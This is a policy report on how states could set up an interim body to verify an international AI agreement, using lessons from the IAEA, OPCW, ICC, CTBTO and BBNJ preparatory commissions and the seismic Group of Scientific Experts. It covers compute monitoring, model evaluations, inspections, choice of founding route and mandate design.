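# Building an AI verification body before a treaty is in force: lessons from treaty preparatory commissions

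## What a preparatory commission does, and how five of them fared

A preparatory commission is a temporary body of states that prepares a treaty's permanent organization before the treaty takes effect. Its members draft the organization's rules, hire its first staff and plan its first budget. Where the treaty calls for inspections or monitoring, they may also train inspectors, buy instruments and install sensors. After the treaty takes effect and its members hold their first conference, the commission hands its work and property to the permanent organization and closes down.

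States could set up a similar interim body for artificial intelligence (AI). Whatever its legal form, it would work out how to check compliance with an AI agreement, and practise doing so, before the agreement bound anyone. No such body exists as of December 2026. The older commissions' work and its results are well documented, but whether their methods would suit AI is debatable and depends on how similar the cases are.

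### From signature to entry into force

A treaty among many states becomes binding in stages. Negotiators adopt a text, and governments then sign it to signal that they intend to join. International law expects a signatory not to undermine the treaty's purpose, but a state commits to the main obligations only by ratifying. To ratify, it completes the procedure its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and deposits a formal document with an agreed keeper such as the UN Secretary-General. It may then have to wait for other states before the treaty enters into force, which means that the treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it. Each of those states is then called a "state party".

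Each treaty sets its own threshold for entering into force. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States (Gesetzblatt der DDR, East Germany's law gazette, 1974). The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, followed by a 180-day wait. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) needs ratification by all 44 states it lists, and it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature.

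The gap between signature and entry into force can last months or decades, and the people who set up a commission cannot know in advance which it will be. The IAEA's founders waited nine months, from signature on 26 October 1956 to entry into force on 29 July 1957, according to UK Parliament's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956), an official treaty record.

### Why the machinery has to come first

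The chemical weapons case shows the timing problem most clearly. When the Convention took effect on 29 April 1997, the UN Secretary-General had 30 days to convene the first conference of states parties, and those states had 30 days to declare their weapons, production plants and relevant chemical industry. Inspections began in June. If nobody had trained an inspector or tested a sampling kit before 29 April, the new Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would have had no way to check the declarations it received.

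The OPCW commission planned for this in two phases, according to its *Final Report* (1997). Phase I began in 1993, with an authorised staff that settled at 123. Phase II was to cover the 180 days that the Convention set between the 65th ratification and entry into force. The planners thought the 65th ratification might come as early as July 1994, but it came on 31 October 1996. The staff ceiling then rose to 229, and 148 trainee inspectors started their courses in January 1997. By April the commission had bought about 15,000 items of equipment, and the trainees were already using three quarters of them.

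Six months was still tight. On 11 April 1997, eighteen days before the Convention took effect, the secretariat had filled only 175 of its posts. Even that pace was possible only because of slower work done earlier. Member states had spent years agreeing on what each instrument had to do, down to the contents of decontamination kits, and the commission's laboratory had opened the previous September. Money can speed up recruitment, but it does much less to help 162 governments agree on what an inspector may carry into a chemical plant.

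The founders of the test-ban commission reasoned the same way. According to *The Preparatory Commission*, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization's (CTBTO) account of its own origins, the signatories created an interim organization because verification required so much work and had to be fully operational on the day the treaty entered into force. The plan called for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, many of them in remote places.

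### The usual parts

Most commissions have a similar structure. A plenary of all member states makes the formal decisions. Working groups, open to the same states, do most of the negotiating between plenary sessions. A provisional secretariat of paid staff, led by an executive secretary, does the daily and technical work.

The CTBTO commission has two working groups. Mayhew and Höfter, in *Navigating the CTBTO*, describe Working Group A as a two- or three-day meeting on budgets and administration, attended mostly by diplomats who live in Vienna. Working Group B deals with verification, meets for about ten days and is attended by technical experts who fly in from their capitals. The OPCW commission used the same A and B division, and its Working Group B set up twenty expert groups on subjects such as inspection equipment, confidentiality and old or abandoned weapons. The OPCW commission held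 sixteen sessions under nine successive chairmen and took every decision by consensus.

Some commissions have no technical staff of their own. The commission for the International Criminal Court met at UN headquarters, and the UN Secretariat prepared its papers. A UN office for ocean affairs served as interim secretariat to the commission for the high-seas biodiversity treaty, according to the French policy institute IDDRI (2026). Borrowed staff can be enough for a commission that only drafts texts. A commission that installs sensors or trains inspectors needs engineers, purchasing rules and the legal power to sign contracts, and an interim AI body would probably be this kind of commission.

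Preparatory commissions can struggle early on to set up even their basic parts. The CTBTO commission first met on 20 November 1996 and suspended its session two days later. The official record, CTBTO Preparatory Commission (1997), gives lack of time as the reason, but Johnson (1996), in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO*, reported that the members had failed to agree on the budget, structure or personnel. The session resumed in March 1997, and the secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March, almost four months after the first meeting. By then 142 states had signed the treaty, so a shortage of members is unlikely to explain the delay.

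### Five commissions compared

The five cases below run from the 1950s to the present. The years are those in which each commission did its main work.

| Commission | Founding instrument | Years of work | Main products | Built verification? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Annex I to the IAEA Statute, 26 October 1956 | 1956–57 | First-year programme, staffing plan and budget | No | Statute in force 29 July 1957; permanent agency |
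| OPCW | Paris Resolution, 13 January 1993 | 1993–97 | Draft rules and inspection guidelines, laboratory, equipment store, inspectors in training | Yes, an inspection force | Convention in force 29 April 1997; 125 inspections by the end of that year |
| International Criminal Court | Resolution F of the Rome Conference, 17 July 1998 | 1999–2002 | Rules of procedure and evidence, definitions of crimes, first budget | No; a court had no need of it | Rome Statute in force 1 July 2002; permanent court |
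| CTBTO | Resolution of the signatories, 19 November 1996 | 1996 to now | Monitoring network, data centre, inspection exercises, draft manuals | Yes, a global monitoring system | Treaty not in force; commission still at work |
| High-seas biodiversity (BBNJ) | UN General Assembly resolution 78/272, 24 April 2024 | 2024–26 | Draft decisions for the first conference, some with disputed wording | No | Agreement in force 17 January 2026; first conference planned for January 2027 |

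**IAEA.** The Statute exempted its annex on the commission from the 18-ratification rule, so the commission could start on the day of signing. *Atoms for Peace*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, counts seventy signatories that day, but only 18 states sat on the commission, including the United States and the Soviet Union. The *Report of the Preparatory Commission of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957), which was approved unanimously, covered the new agency's first-year programme, staff and budget. The commission built nothing for safeguards, the inspections and accounting that guard against military use of nuclear material. It expected the agency's first-year safeguards work to consist mostly of examining project designs, and recommended that the agency study and develop its own methods "from the start". This was defensible for an agency with few projects to inspect, but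 it means that the IAEA, the model people most often propose for AI, offers little guidance on building verification before a treaty is in force.

**OPCW.** The OPCW's preparatory commission came closest of the five to complete success. The first conference of states parties met in May 1997 and approved more than 70 decisions, most of which the commission had already taken, according to Leklem's *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational*. OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) records that the new organization had completed 125 inspections in 22 countries by the end of December.

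The states were less ready than the inspectors. Of 87 states parties that owed a declaration within 30 days, 31 delivered one on time. By the end of the year, 73 of 105 states parties had delivered one, but many of the declarations were incomplete. The commission had tried to prepare states through donor-funded regional seminars and training for the national offices that would compile the declarations. Donors gave under 600,000 guilders in all for this work, compared with regular budgets of 115.5 million guilders for Phase I alone. This suggests that preparing governments for inspection is a separate job from preparing inspectors, and that a commission can prepare its inspectors well and still leave governments unready.

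**International Criminal Court.** This commission drafted legal texts for the court. The Rome Conference gave it until 30 June 2000 to finish two central ones, the rules of procedure and evidence and the detailed definitions of crimes, and it adopted both that day. *A guide to the report of the Preparatory Commission* (Preparatory Commission for the International Criminal Court, 2002) lists the rest, from financial regulations to the first budget. The tenth and last session opened on 1 July 2002, the day the Rome Statute entered into force, and closed on 12 July. The commission did not complete a provision for the crime of aggression, though it worked on one in nine of its ten sessions. It instead sent the court's governing assembly a discussion paper, a list of rival proposals and a draft resolution on continuing the work.

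**CTBTO.** The test-ban commission has achieved the most technically, but its position is the least settled. Mayhew and Höfter count more than 300 monitoring facilities in 89 countries as of 2024, all sending data to a centre in Vienna. The commission also runs on-site inspection exercises. CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) keeps the commission in existence until the close of the first conference of states parties. That conference has not taken place because the treaty is not in force. By November 2026 the commission, which its founders designed as temporary, had existed for 30 years.

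**BBNJ.** The agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction covers life in the high seas. The General Assembly created its commission on 24 April 2024, according to *Summary report, 23 March* (2026), Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report on the commission's final session. (Harvard University's *Preparatory Commission* page gives 14 April, which was a Sunday.) The agreement took effect between the second and third sessions, so the members finished their work with the deadline already running. They settled how to set up an information-sharing platform and a special fund, but forwarded the conference's rules of procedure and financial rules with the disputed wording in brackets. The co-chairs had warned that such disputes would be no easier to resolve at the conference. They recommended holding it from 11 to 22 January 2027, and the commission's mandate lasts until the conference closes.

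All four of the commissions whose treaties took effect left something important unfinished. The IAEA's commission did not settle its inspection methods, and the criminal court's did not settle the crime of aggression. The BBNJ members could not agree on their own rulebook, and the OPCW commission's final report has a section of unresolved issues, including the list of equipment that inspectors could use. A commission can turn a political agreement into procedures but struggles to produce the agreement, which explains these gaps better than a lack of time does. The OPCW commission had more than four years and the IAEA's had less than one, yet both left work unfinished. For an AI body, the warning sign would be a technical working group that returns to the same disputed paragraph session after session.

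### What an AI interim body would prepare

An AI agreement would need at least three kinds of checking. Existing proposals differ in the details, so the rules below are only illustrations.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, and monitoring it means checking where AI chips are and what kind of work they do. A rule might cap any single training run at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A run's total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40 percent of that, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and would need about 290 days to reach the cap. A site with 10,000 such chips would need almost eight years. A monitor who knows how many chips a site holds can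 therefore rule out many sites without seeing any code. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the UN, lists the amount and location of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon. It also notes that renting capacity in another country is a way around such checks.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A rule might, for example, bar companies from releasing a model that can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. Evaluators would give the model an agreed set of tasks and compare its results with an agreed threshold. Completing the tasks would show that the model has the ability, but failing them would not prove that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have prompted it poorly. Looking inside the model would help, but the UN Scientific Advisory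 Board considers current techniques for doing so inadequate for reliable verification.

In an on-site inspection, international inspectors visit a facility to check a declaration or a suspicion. A rule suited to this kind of check would require every data centre with more than a set number of AI chips to declare how many it has and what they are for. Inspectors would count the chips and compare the operator's records with the declaration. This function has the most direct precedent of the three. The OPCW's inspectors found errors and inconsistencies in national declarations within their first seven months.

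Monitoring also has a precedent in the CTBTO's stations, but evaluation has no close match in any of the five cases. Methods for establishing that a model is dangerous are less settled than those for identifying a chemical weapon. A chemist can identify sarin by its structure, and a sample that tests positive in one competent laboratory should test positive in another.

The technology is also less mature than it was for the older commissions. Under its founding resolution, the CTBTO commission was to take over a seismic monitoring trial that an international group of scientists was already running, so it began with a working prototype. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree about whether checks built into AI chips could ever work between rival states. Optimists say it could take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists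 think it impossible. Both views are reasons to start before a treaty is in force, if only to find out which is correct. But an AI interim body would have to do research, whereas the OPCW commission could mostly specify, test and buy equipment.

### How far the comparison reaches

Five cases are too few to show what makes a preparatory commission succeed, and they are not a random sample. States cared enough about each treaty to prepare for it, so an organization's smooth start may owe as much to that political support as to the commission's work. A fair test would include similar treaties that had no preparatory commission, and the table has none. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security arrangements, including the IAEA and the OPCW. It concludes that strong inspection powers were vital and that the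 lack of them weakened the ban on biological weapons. This is evidence for having verification, but little evidence on whether to build it early, because the study deals with agreements already in operation.

Only two of the five commissions, those for the OPCW and the CTBTO, built large inspection or monitoring systems. Lessons about training inspectors or running sensors before a treaty is in force therefore rest on two examples with very different outcomes. Lessons about drafting rules and budgets draw on all five commissions and deserve more confidence.

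None of the five commissions dealt with a technology led by private companies. The chemical case comes closest, since the OPCW commission had expert groups on industrial declarations and chemical industry issues, and a branch of its secretariat handled relations with industry. But the weapons belonged to governments, and in 1997 inspectors spent 92 percent of their 7,565 working days on chemical weapons and the sites that made, stored or destroyed them. They spent only 594 days on other declared facilities, including those of the chemical industry. In AI, companies own the most capable models and much of the hardware, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. This concentration could help an interim body, which would have fewer companies to deal with. But even if governments agreed to inspections, they could still depend on firms for access, data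 and skilled people.

The last difference is the hardest to overcome. All five commissions worked from a finished text and a list of things to prepare, although their members could argue about what a clause required. States have adopted no such text on AI, so an interim body would have to choose what to prepare for or wait for negotiators to tell it.

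## Choosing where to start: expert group, existing institutes or signed treaty

Without a treaty text, the founders of an interim AI body would first have to decide what to base it on. They have four realistic options. States could set up a technical expert group before negotiations begin. They could give a verification mandate to the network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, could open a bilateral technical channel. Or states could wait until they sign a treaty and create a commission then, as they did for chemical weapons and the test ban.

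Before the test ban had a commission, the Group of Scientific Experts spent twenty years working out how to detect underground nuclear explosions from a distance. The CTBTO commission then took over the group's third large seismic trial. The group is the closest precedent for building AI verification without a treaty text.

### The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996

Governments had tried shorter meetings first. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that at a 1958 conference of experts in Geneva, the British delegation proposed a worldwide system of 160 to 170 control posts on land, which was never built. Console, an Italian seismologist and member of the later group, also describes an expert meeting in July 1973 at the multilateral disarmament forum in Geneva now called the Conference on Disarmament. Two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left that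 meeting convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a standing group with a political mandate and a steady agenda.

Sweden submitted a working paper on cooperative monitoring on 26 March 1976. On 22 July the forum created the group to "specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system", and the first session opened on 2 August. Experts from 21 member states attended at least one of the first four sessions, and six other states took part by invitation. The Soviet Union missed the first session but joined within a year. The first chairman was Swedish and the scientific secretary Norwegian, so two states without nuclear weapons held the leading posts.

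By 1978 the group had a basic design in which more than 50 seismic stations would record ground motion and international data centres would combine their reports to locate and time each event. Stations would routinely send a short summary of every signal, including its arrival time and amplitude, which the group called Level I data. They would send the full recording, or Level II data, only on request. This suited the technology of the time, since the experts were exchanging their early bulletins by telex at about 80 bits per second.

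The group's first large test, GSETT-1, ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984 and used Level I data only. Dahlman (2013) writes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* that 75 stations in 37 countries took part, and that experimental data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed their reports. Most of the events were natural earthquakes, so the group could practise every day without needing a nuclear explosion.

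GSETT-2 added full recordings and ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991, with 60 stations in 34 countries and a fourth data centre in Canberra. The group's 1991 report to the Conference on Disarmament described several problems. About half of the stations were in or around Europe. Of some 65,000 signal reports, roughly 20 percent arrived late and more than half could not be matched to any event. All four centres reported only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins. *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, by North and Stead, explains that reconciling the centres' results was so complex that the group decided a single centre would be better.

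GSETT-3 began full operation on 1 January 1995 with one prototype data centre, in Arlington, Virginia. Sixty countries took part, and 49 of them supplied stations. The network included 43 primary stations, which sent data continuously, and 90 auxiliary stations, which sent data on request. In that first year the centre published a reviewed list of each day's events within 48 hours. Better computers and rapid political change made this possible. North and Stead write that the political change had removed long-standing objections to sharing continuous data in real time.

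### What the test-ban treaty inherited

The group did not negotiate the treaty, but the negotiators' mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, required them to take the group's work into account. In September 1995 they asked the group for enough technical material to settle the list of auxiliary stations, according to Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer (1995).

When the negotiations ended in 1996, much of the seismic network was already running. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) counted 32 of the treaty's 50 planned primary stations in the trial, but only 38 of its 120 auxiliary stations. The group had expected most of the trial's 90 auxiliary stations to join the treaty network, but too many were in North America, Europe and Australia, where stations happened to be available. A voluntary AI trial would probably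 have the same bias, covering many data centres in friendly countries and few where suspicion is greatest.

The prototype data centre kept publishing until the CTBTO commission's own centre in Vienna took over on 20 February 2000. The prototype's software moved there in stages, and many of the people moved too. Dahlman, who had chaired the group since 1983, led the commission's working group on verification from 1996 to 2006, according to the CTBTO.

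The treaty also allows a rough comparison between technologies with and without early preparation. For political reasons, the group's work covered only seismic monitoring. The treaty added underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the four, largely because of the group's work. Dahlman recalls that monitoring of low-frequency sound and radioactive noble gases was at a very early stage when states negotiated the treaty. Both men were insiders judging their own project, and seismology was also a large civilian science. Still, the difference is what one would expect if early preparation helps.

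The group left two hard problems until late. In 1991, after fifteen years, it reported that it had not yet addressed how to identify the source of a seismic event, although it called this crucial for monitoring a test ban. In 1996 it was still recommending the evaluation and introduction of procedures for authenticating data, so that users could be sure nobody had altered them. Scientists who trust one another can work for years without solving either problem. An AI group could make the same mistake if it refined its chip counts but put off asking which training runs are dangerous and whether a host could forge its records. The test-ban system partly avoids the identification problem because its data centre publishes measurements and screens out some events, but does not declare that any event was a nuclear test. An AI body could likewise report what it measured and leave any accusation to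 governments.

The precedent is weaker on access. An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, so a station in Norway can record a test in Kazakhstan without permission. Satellites can see a data centre, but it emits nothing comparable that instruments in another country could detect. An AI expert group would therefore need operators to let it in. Once inside, it could practise on the many ordinary commercial training runs, much as seismologists practise on earthquakes.

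### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

The most direct call for a verification body came on 22 September 2026, when leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN member states to consider a new international body. It would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Singapore among the supporters. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20. The statement asks states only to "consider" a body, so it provides no mandate or money, but the governments that signed it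 might sponsor one.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the United States and China had announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. An incident channel lets governments warn each other, but it doesn't let them check each other's claims.

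China has also sponsored a new organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states signed an agreement to establish in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. According to Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, the agreement creates only two organs, a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. It needs just three ratifications to enter into force. Magliveras mentions no preparatory commission or other interim arrangement, and the founders may have thought the low threshold made one unnecessary. The functions he lists include capacity building, shared technical standards and matching supply with demand among members, but not inspection or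 monitoring. WAICO could host verification work later if its members agreed to add it.

### The four routes compared

The table's ratings are judgments based on the older cases and the diplomatic position in late 2026. Reversibility is how easily states could change or end the arrangement.

| Route | Speed | Legitimacy | Access | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group before negotiations | Months or years, depending on political will | Broad, if a UN forum creates it | Sites and data that states volunteer | High |
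| Network of AI safety institutes | Fast; the staff already exist | Limited outside the member countries | Models that companies agree to share | High |
| US–China technical channel | Fast, if both leaders want it | Strong for the two, weak for others | Potentially the best | Very high; either side can leave |
| Commission created at signature | Slow; needs a finished treaty text | Strongest | What the treaty and its members allow | Low |

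**Expert group.** An expert group can be set up very quickly, as in 1976, but a similar proposal for nuclear disarmament took nine years. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on verifying disarmament in December 2016. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a brief from a London non-governmental organization, described consultations on a new group modelled on the 1976 seismic group. Brazil and Norway later took up the idea. VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) records their argument that a place in the UN system would add legitimacy and help more states contribute. A General Assembly committee did not vote to establish the group until autumn 2025, when the vote was 170 to 2 with 2 abstentions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

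Brazil and Norway wanted their group to develop approaches to problems that might come up in later negotiations, rather than design one particular verification system. That would be a sensible brief for an AI group as well, since nobody knows whether a treaty would limit computing power, model abilities or something else.

States without leading AI companies could sponsor such a group, as Sweden did in 1976. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* makes this case for Australia. A state that hosts leading developers might go easy on them or use inspections to spy on their rivals, and Australia has less reason to do either. The article acknowledges that Australia's alliance with the United States would keep it from looking neutral to Beijing. It proposes that Australia start now, on its own and before any treaty, with a national research programme and voluntary trials in some of its 160 data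 centres. Sweden's group became valuable because Washington and Moscow supplied experts, data and data centres. An AI group would struggle if it failed to attract American and Chinese experts within its first year or two.

**AI safety institutes.** The institutes already employ people who can test models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that an international AI agency grow out of their network in five phases. The institutes would run the first evaluations and then strengthen their network. Governments would use AI summits to develop safeguards, begin to monitor compliance with them, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. The proposal includes a long preparatory phase but no preparatory commission.

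The weakness of the institutes' network is that, as Belfield described it in 2024, it included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and several other partners, but not China. The institutes also have limited powers. Australia's is an advisory body with A$29.9 million over four years and, as the Lowy Institute points out, no explicit verification mandate. An agreement between the Australian government and the developer Anthropic provides for joint safety evaluations, but a company that agrees to a test can usually influence what testers see. If the institutes examine only what developers are willing to show, they are providing a service to companies and gaining little practice in verification.

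**US–China channel.** Two governments can settle practical details faster than sixty, and the United States and China could open the sites that matter most. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn governance goals into claims that each can check, and how they could do verification research that both would trust. The paper presents this as preparation for more capable systems and calls for further research and testing, so it supports a preparatory phase in the form of joint research.

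Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a more demanding arrangement in which each side would declare large training runs in advance and a jointly governed technical secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. Daley warns that this depends on both governments valuing early warning more than secrecy. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join. Other countries host chips and cloud services, so a working system would need their cooperation.

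A bilateral channel might also be hard to widen later. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. The parties inspected each other in 95 percent of the bilateral cases, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution about 47 percent of the time. If American and Chinese officials learn to inspect only each other, other states may have no inspectors to call on.

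**Commission at signature.** A signed treaty would give the interim body a clear list of tasks and the strongest claim to speak for its members. The drawback is lost time, as two treaty-based proposals show. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban the development of superintelligent AI and create an agency with a conference, an executive council and a technical secretariat. Within 120 days of entry into force, states would have to move all but their smallest clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, while the agency monitored the move with on-site inspections. The agency would therefore need inspectors in place before the treaty took effect, but the article that creates it provides for no interim stage. The OPCW commission had more than four years to prepare for a comparable rush.

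Andersson Sundén and colleagues also take a treaty as given. At a research event organized by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, they proposed an organization with the OPCW's institutional form and a monitoring network like the CTBTO's. Anomalies found through continuous monitoring would trigger inspections. Their essay does not discuss a preparatory phase, but parts of the design could start without a treaty. States could already pool data on chip exports, and companies could volunteer data on how their chips are used.

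An expert group looks like the best of the four starting points, because states can create it without a treaty text and keep it open to both the United States and China. The institutes could lend it staff, and a US–China channel could supply trial sites. If states later agreed on a treaty, a commission could take over the group's methods and people, as the CTBTO commission did. This sequence is a proposal, and only one treaty has followed anything like it.

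### Whether preparation delays agreement

Some critics would see this as a way to avoid commitments. A government that dislikes limits on AI can pay for research into checking them and then present the research as progress. The history of the Group of Scientific Experts partly supports this objection. VERTIC writes that states created the group when there was little or no political appetite for a test ban, and they went on testing weapons while it met. Delegations also disagreed about the group's purpose. In a report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), some insisted that its work was "organically linked" to progress on a treaty, while others replied that such matters lay outside its technical responsibilities.

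Better tools may also fail to settle the real dispute. In 1958 the Soviet side estimated that seismic monitoring would leave about 20 ambiguous events a year to inspect, while the American side estimated 100. By early 1963 the two sides were arguing over how many inspections to allow. Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Disagreement persists in the nuclear field, where the Russian Federation has noted that a UN group of governmental experts could not agree on whether developing verification tools ahead of negotiations was worthwhile.

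States are unlikely to accept limits they cannot check. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, banned all nuclear tests except those underground, which were the hardest to verify without inspections. Dahlman says that participants in the seismic work saw it as neither a substitute for negotiations nor a promise to begin them. This ambiguity helped keep reluctant governments involved.

On balance, the record favours preparing early, because the group's work meant that negotiators had a tested design and dozens of working stations when governments finally wanted a treaty. This is a narrower reason than supporters sometimes give. The end of the Cold War probably did more than any seismic test to make a comprehensive ban possible, and nobody can say whether the treaty would have come sooner without the group.

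Delay would do more harm in AI, because Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The seismic group took eight years to reach its first large test. An AI expert group would need to run a first trial within months, using whatever methods it had. Governments could make simpler commitments, such as reporting serious incidents, before the group finishes. A government that pays for workshops but will not lend a data centre for a trial is probably using the group to stall.

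## Writing the mandate and guarding against mission creep

Whichever route states choose, they will need a mandate, a written statement of what the interim body may and may not do. If it is too narrow, staff may be unable to run a trial in a real data centre. If it is too loose, governments and companies will not know what the body might do with their data and may refuse to share any. A loose mandate also makes mission creep more likely, where the body's work grows beyond the tasks its members gave it.

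### The task lists of 1993 and 1996

The OPCW and CTBTO commissions are the most useful models because both had to build verification systems. Negotiators in the Conference on Disarmament had drafted the OPCW commission's mandate, the Paris Resolution, by August 1992, and states adopted it in January 1993. The CTBTO commission's mandate, the November 1996 resolution that created the commission, repeats long passages of the OPCW draft. The table sorts the tasks in both mandates into four kinds.

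| Kind of task | Chemical weapons (1992 draft) | Test ban (1996 resolution) |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Recruit and train staff; buy and standardize equipment | Recruit and train staff; develop and test the monitoring network and data centre; obtain and test inspection equipment |
| Draft procedures | 23 listed agreements, provisions and guidelines; first-year budget; financial rules | Five manuals for monitoring and one for inspections; model agreements with host states; first-year budget; financial rules |
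| Operate provisionally | Nothing | Run the network and data centre "as necessary" before their formal commissioning |
| Promote ratification | Nothing, though signatories could ask for advice on national laws | Follow ratifications and advise signatories that ask for help |

The two commissions differed mainly in provisional operation, which means running a monitoring system and sharing its data before the treaty is in force. The chemical commission had little to operate, since states owed no declarations until the Convention took effect. The test-ban commission's mandate called for an "uninterrupted transition" from the experts' seismic trial to the permanent network, so the resolution also let it spend members' money on running costs.

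An interim AI body would need similar wording if it were to run pilot monitors. In *Draft Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission*, Kenyon and Sims (2000) adapted both mandates for a proposed biological weapons organization. Kenyon had led the OPCW commission's secretariat. He and Sims left out the operating clause because they expected the new commission to have no operational work. But they wrote that if its staff were to collect and analyse states' declarations, the resolution should give them "a clear mandate" to do so.

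Founders also have to decide how detailed the list should be. Feakes and Kenyon (2000), in *The CWC Paris Resolution*, found that the chemical commission had settled only 10 of its 23 listed drafts by the first conference of states parties. Its members had meanwhile identified 46 further issues, of which the conference settled two. The OPCW started work with around 60 open issues and could still carry out inspections. Some questions that diplomats had debated for years became easy once inspectors had experience, and others never needed an answer. Kenyon had an interest in showing that the gaps did little harm, but the early inspections support the claim. An AI mandate could therefore list only the few procedures that a first pilot needs and leave the rest until staff have run the pilot.

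A numbered list of tasks makes it easier to hold a commission to account. For the OPCW, the *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997) set out results against the paragraphs of the Paris Resolution. An early working group report to the CTBTO Preparatory Commission proposed milestones for the monitoring system and recommended that members review them at later meetings.

Both commissions also had a treaty that limited their work. The appendix to the 1996 resolution cites a treaty article or protocol paragraph beside almost every verification task. An AI body founded before a treaty would have no such provisions to cite, so mission creep would be harder to spot. Its members could instead adopt a short list of technical questions, such as whether outsiders can count a site's chips without entering the server halls. Staff would then have to show which question each project helps to answer.

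### Data for the secretariat, judgement for states

The CTBTO commission supplies data and analysis, and states decide whether anyone has broken the rules. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, cites a paragraph in the treaty's protocol that leaves the final judgement on any event to them. The treaty also does not provide for calculating an explosion's yield, the energy it releases.

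Under the treaty (CTBTO, 2023), the permanent secretariat will receive, process, analyse and report on monitoring data. A state that suspects a violation will take its concern to an Executive Council of 51 member states. The council can ask the suspected state to correct the problem by a deadline, or bring the matter to the full conference.

Other treaties give their staff a larger role. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) notes that IAEA inspectors report non-compliance to their director-general, who must pass the report to the agency's board. The OPCW's secretariat must tell its council about any "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties about compliance". A permanent AI organization might well follow one of these models, but an interim body has a weaker case for it, because there are no binding rules to break until an agreement is in force.

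The commission in Vienna also cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site. An on-site inspection needs the votes of at least 30 members of a council that will not exist until the treaty is in force and the first conference of states parties elects it. The commission may only prepare for inspections by writing the manual, training inspectors and testing equipment.

The treaty's procedure for clarifying doubts is unavailable for the same reason. Once the treaty is in force, a state can question another state directly, ask the secretariat for relevant information, or go through the council. The council will have 24 hours to forward the question, the other state 48 hours to answer it, and the council another 24 hours to pass the answer back. The 1996 appendix suggested that the commission draft detailed procedures for this, but Chalmers and Wingo found that the mechanism had received far less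 attention than the sensors and inspections. An AI body could easily repeat this mistake, since engineers can build a monitor without agreeing on what to do when it finds something.

### Two tests of the line

North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 were an easy case for this division between data and judgement. The monitoring system detected all six, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), which showed that a provisional system could work. But North Korea also declared the tests, so governments did not need anyone in Vienna to tell them what had happened. It has never signed the treaty, so the question of compliance did not arise.

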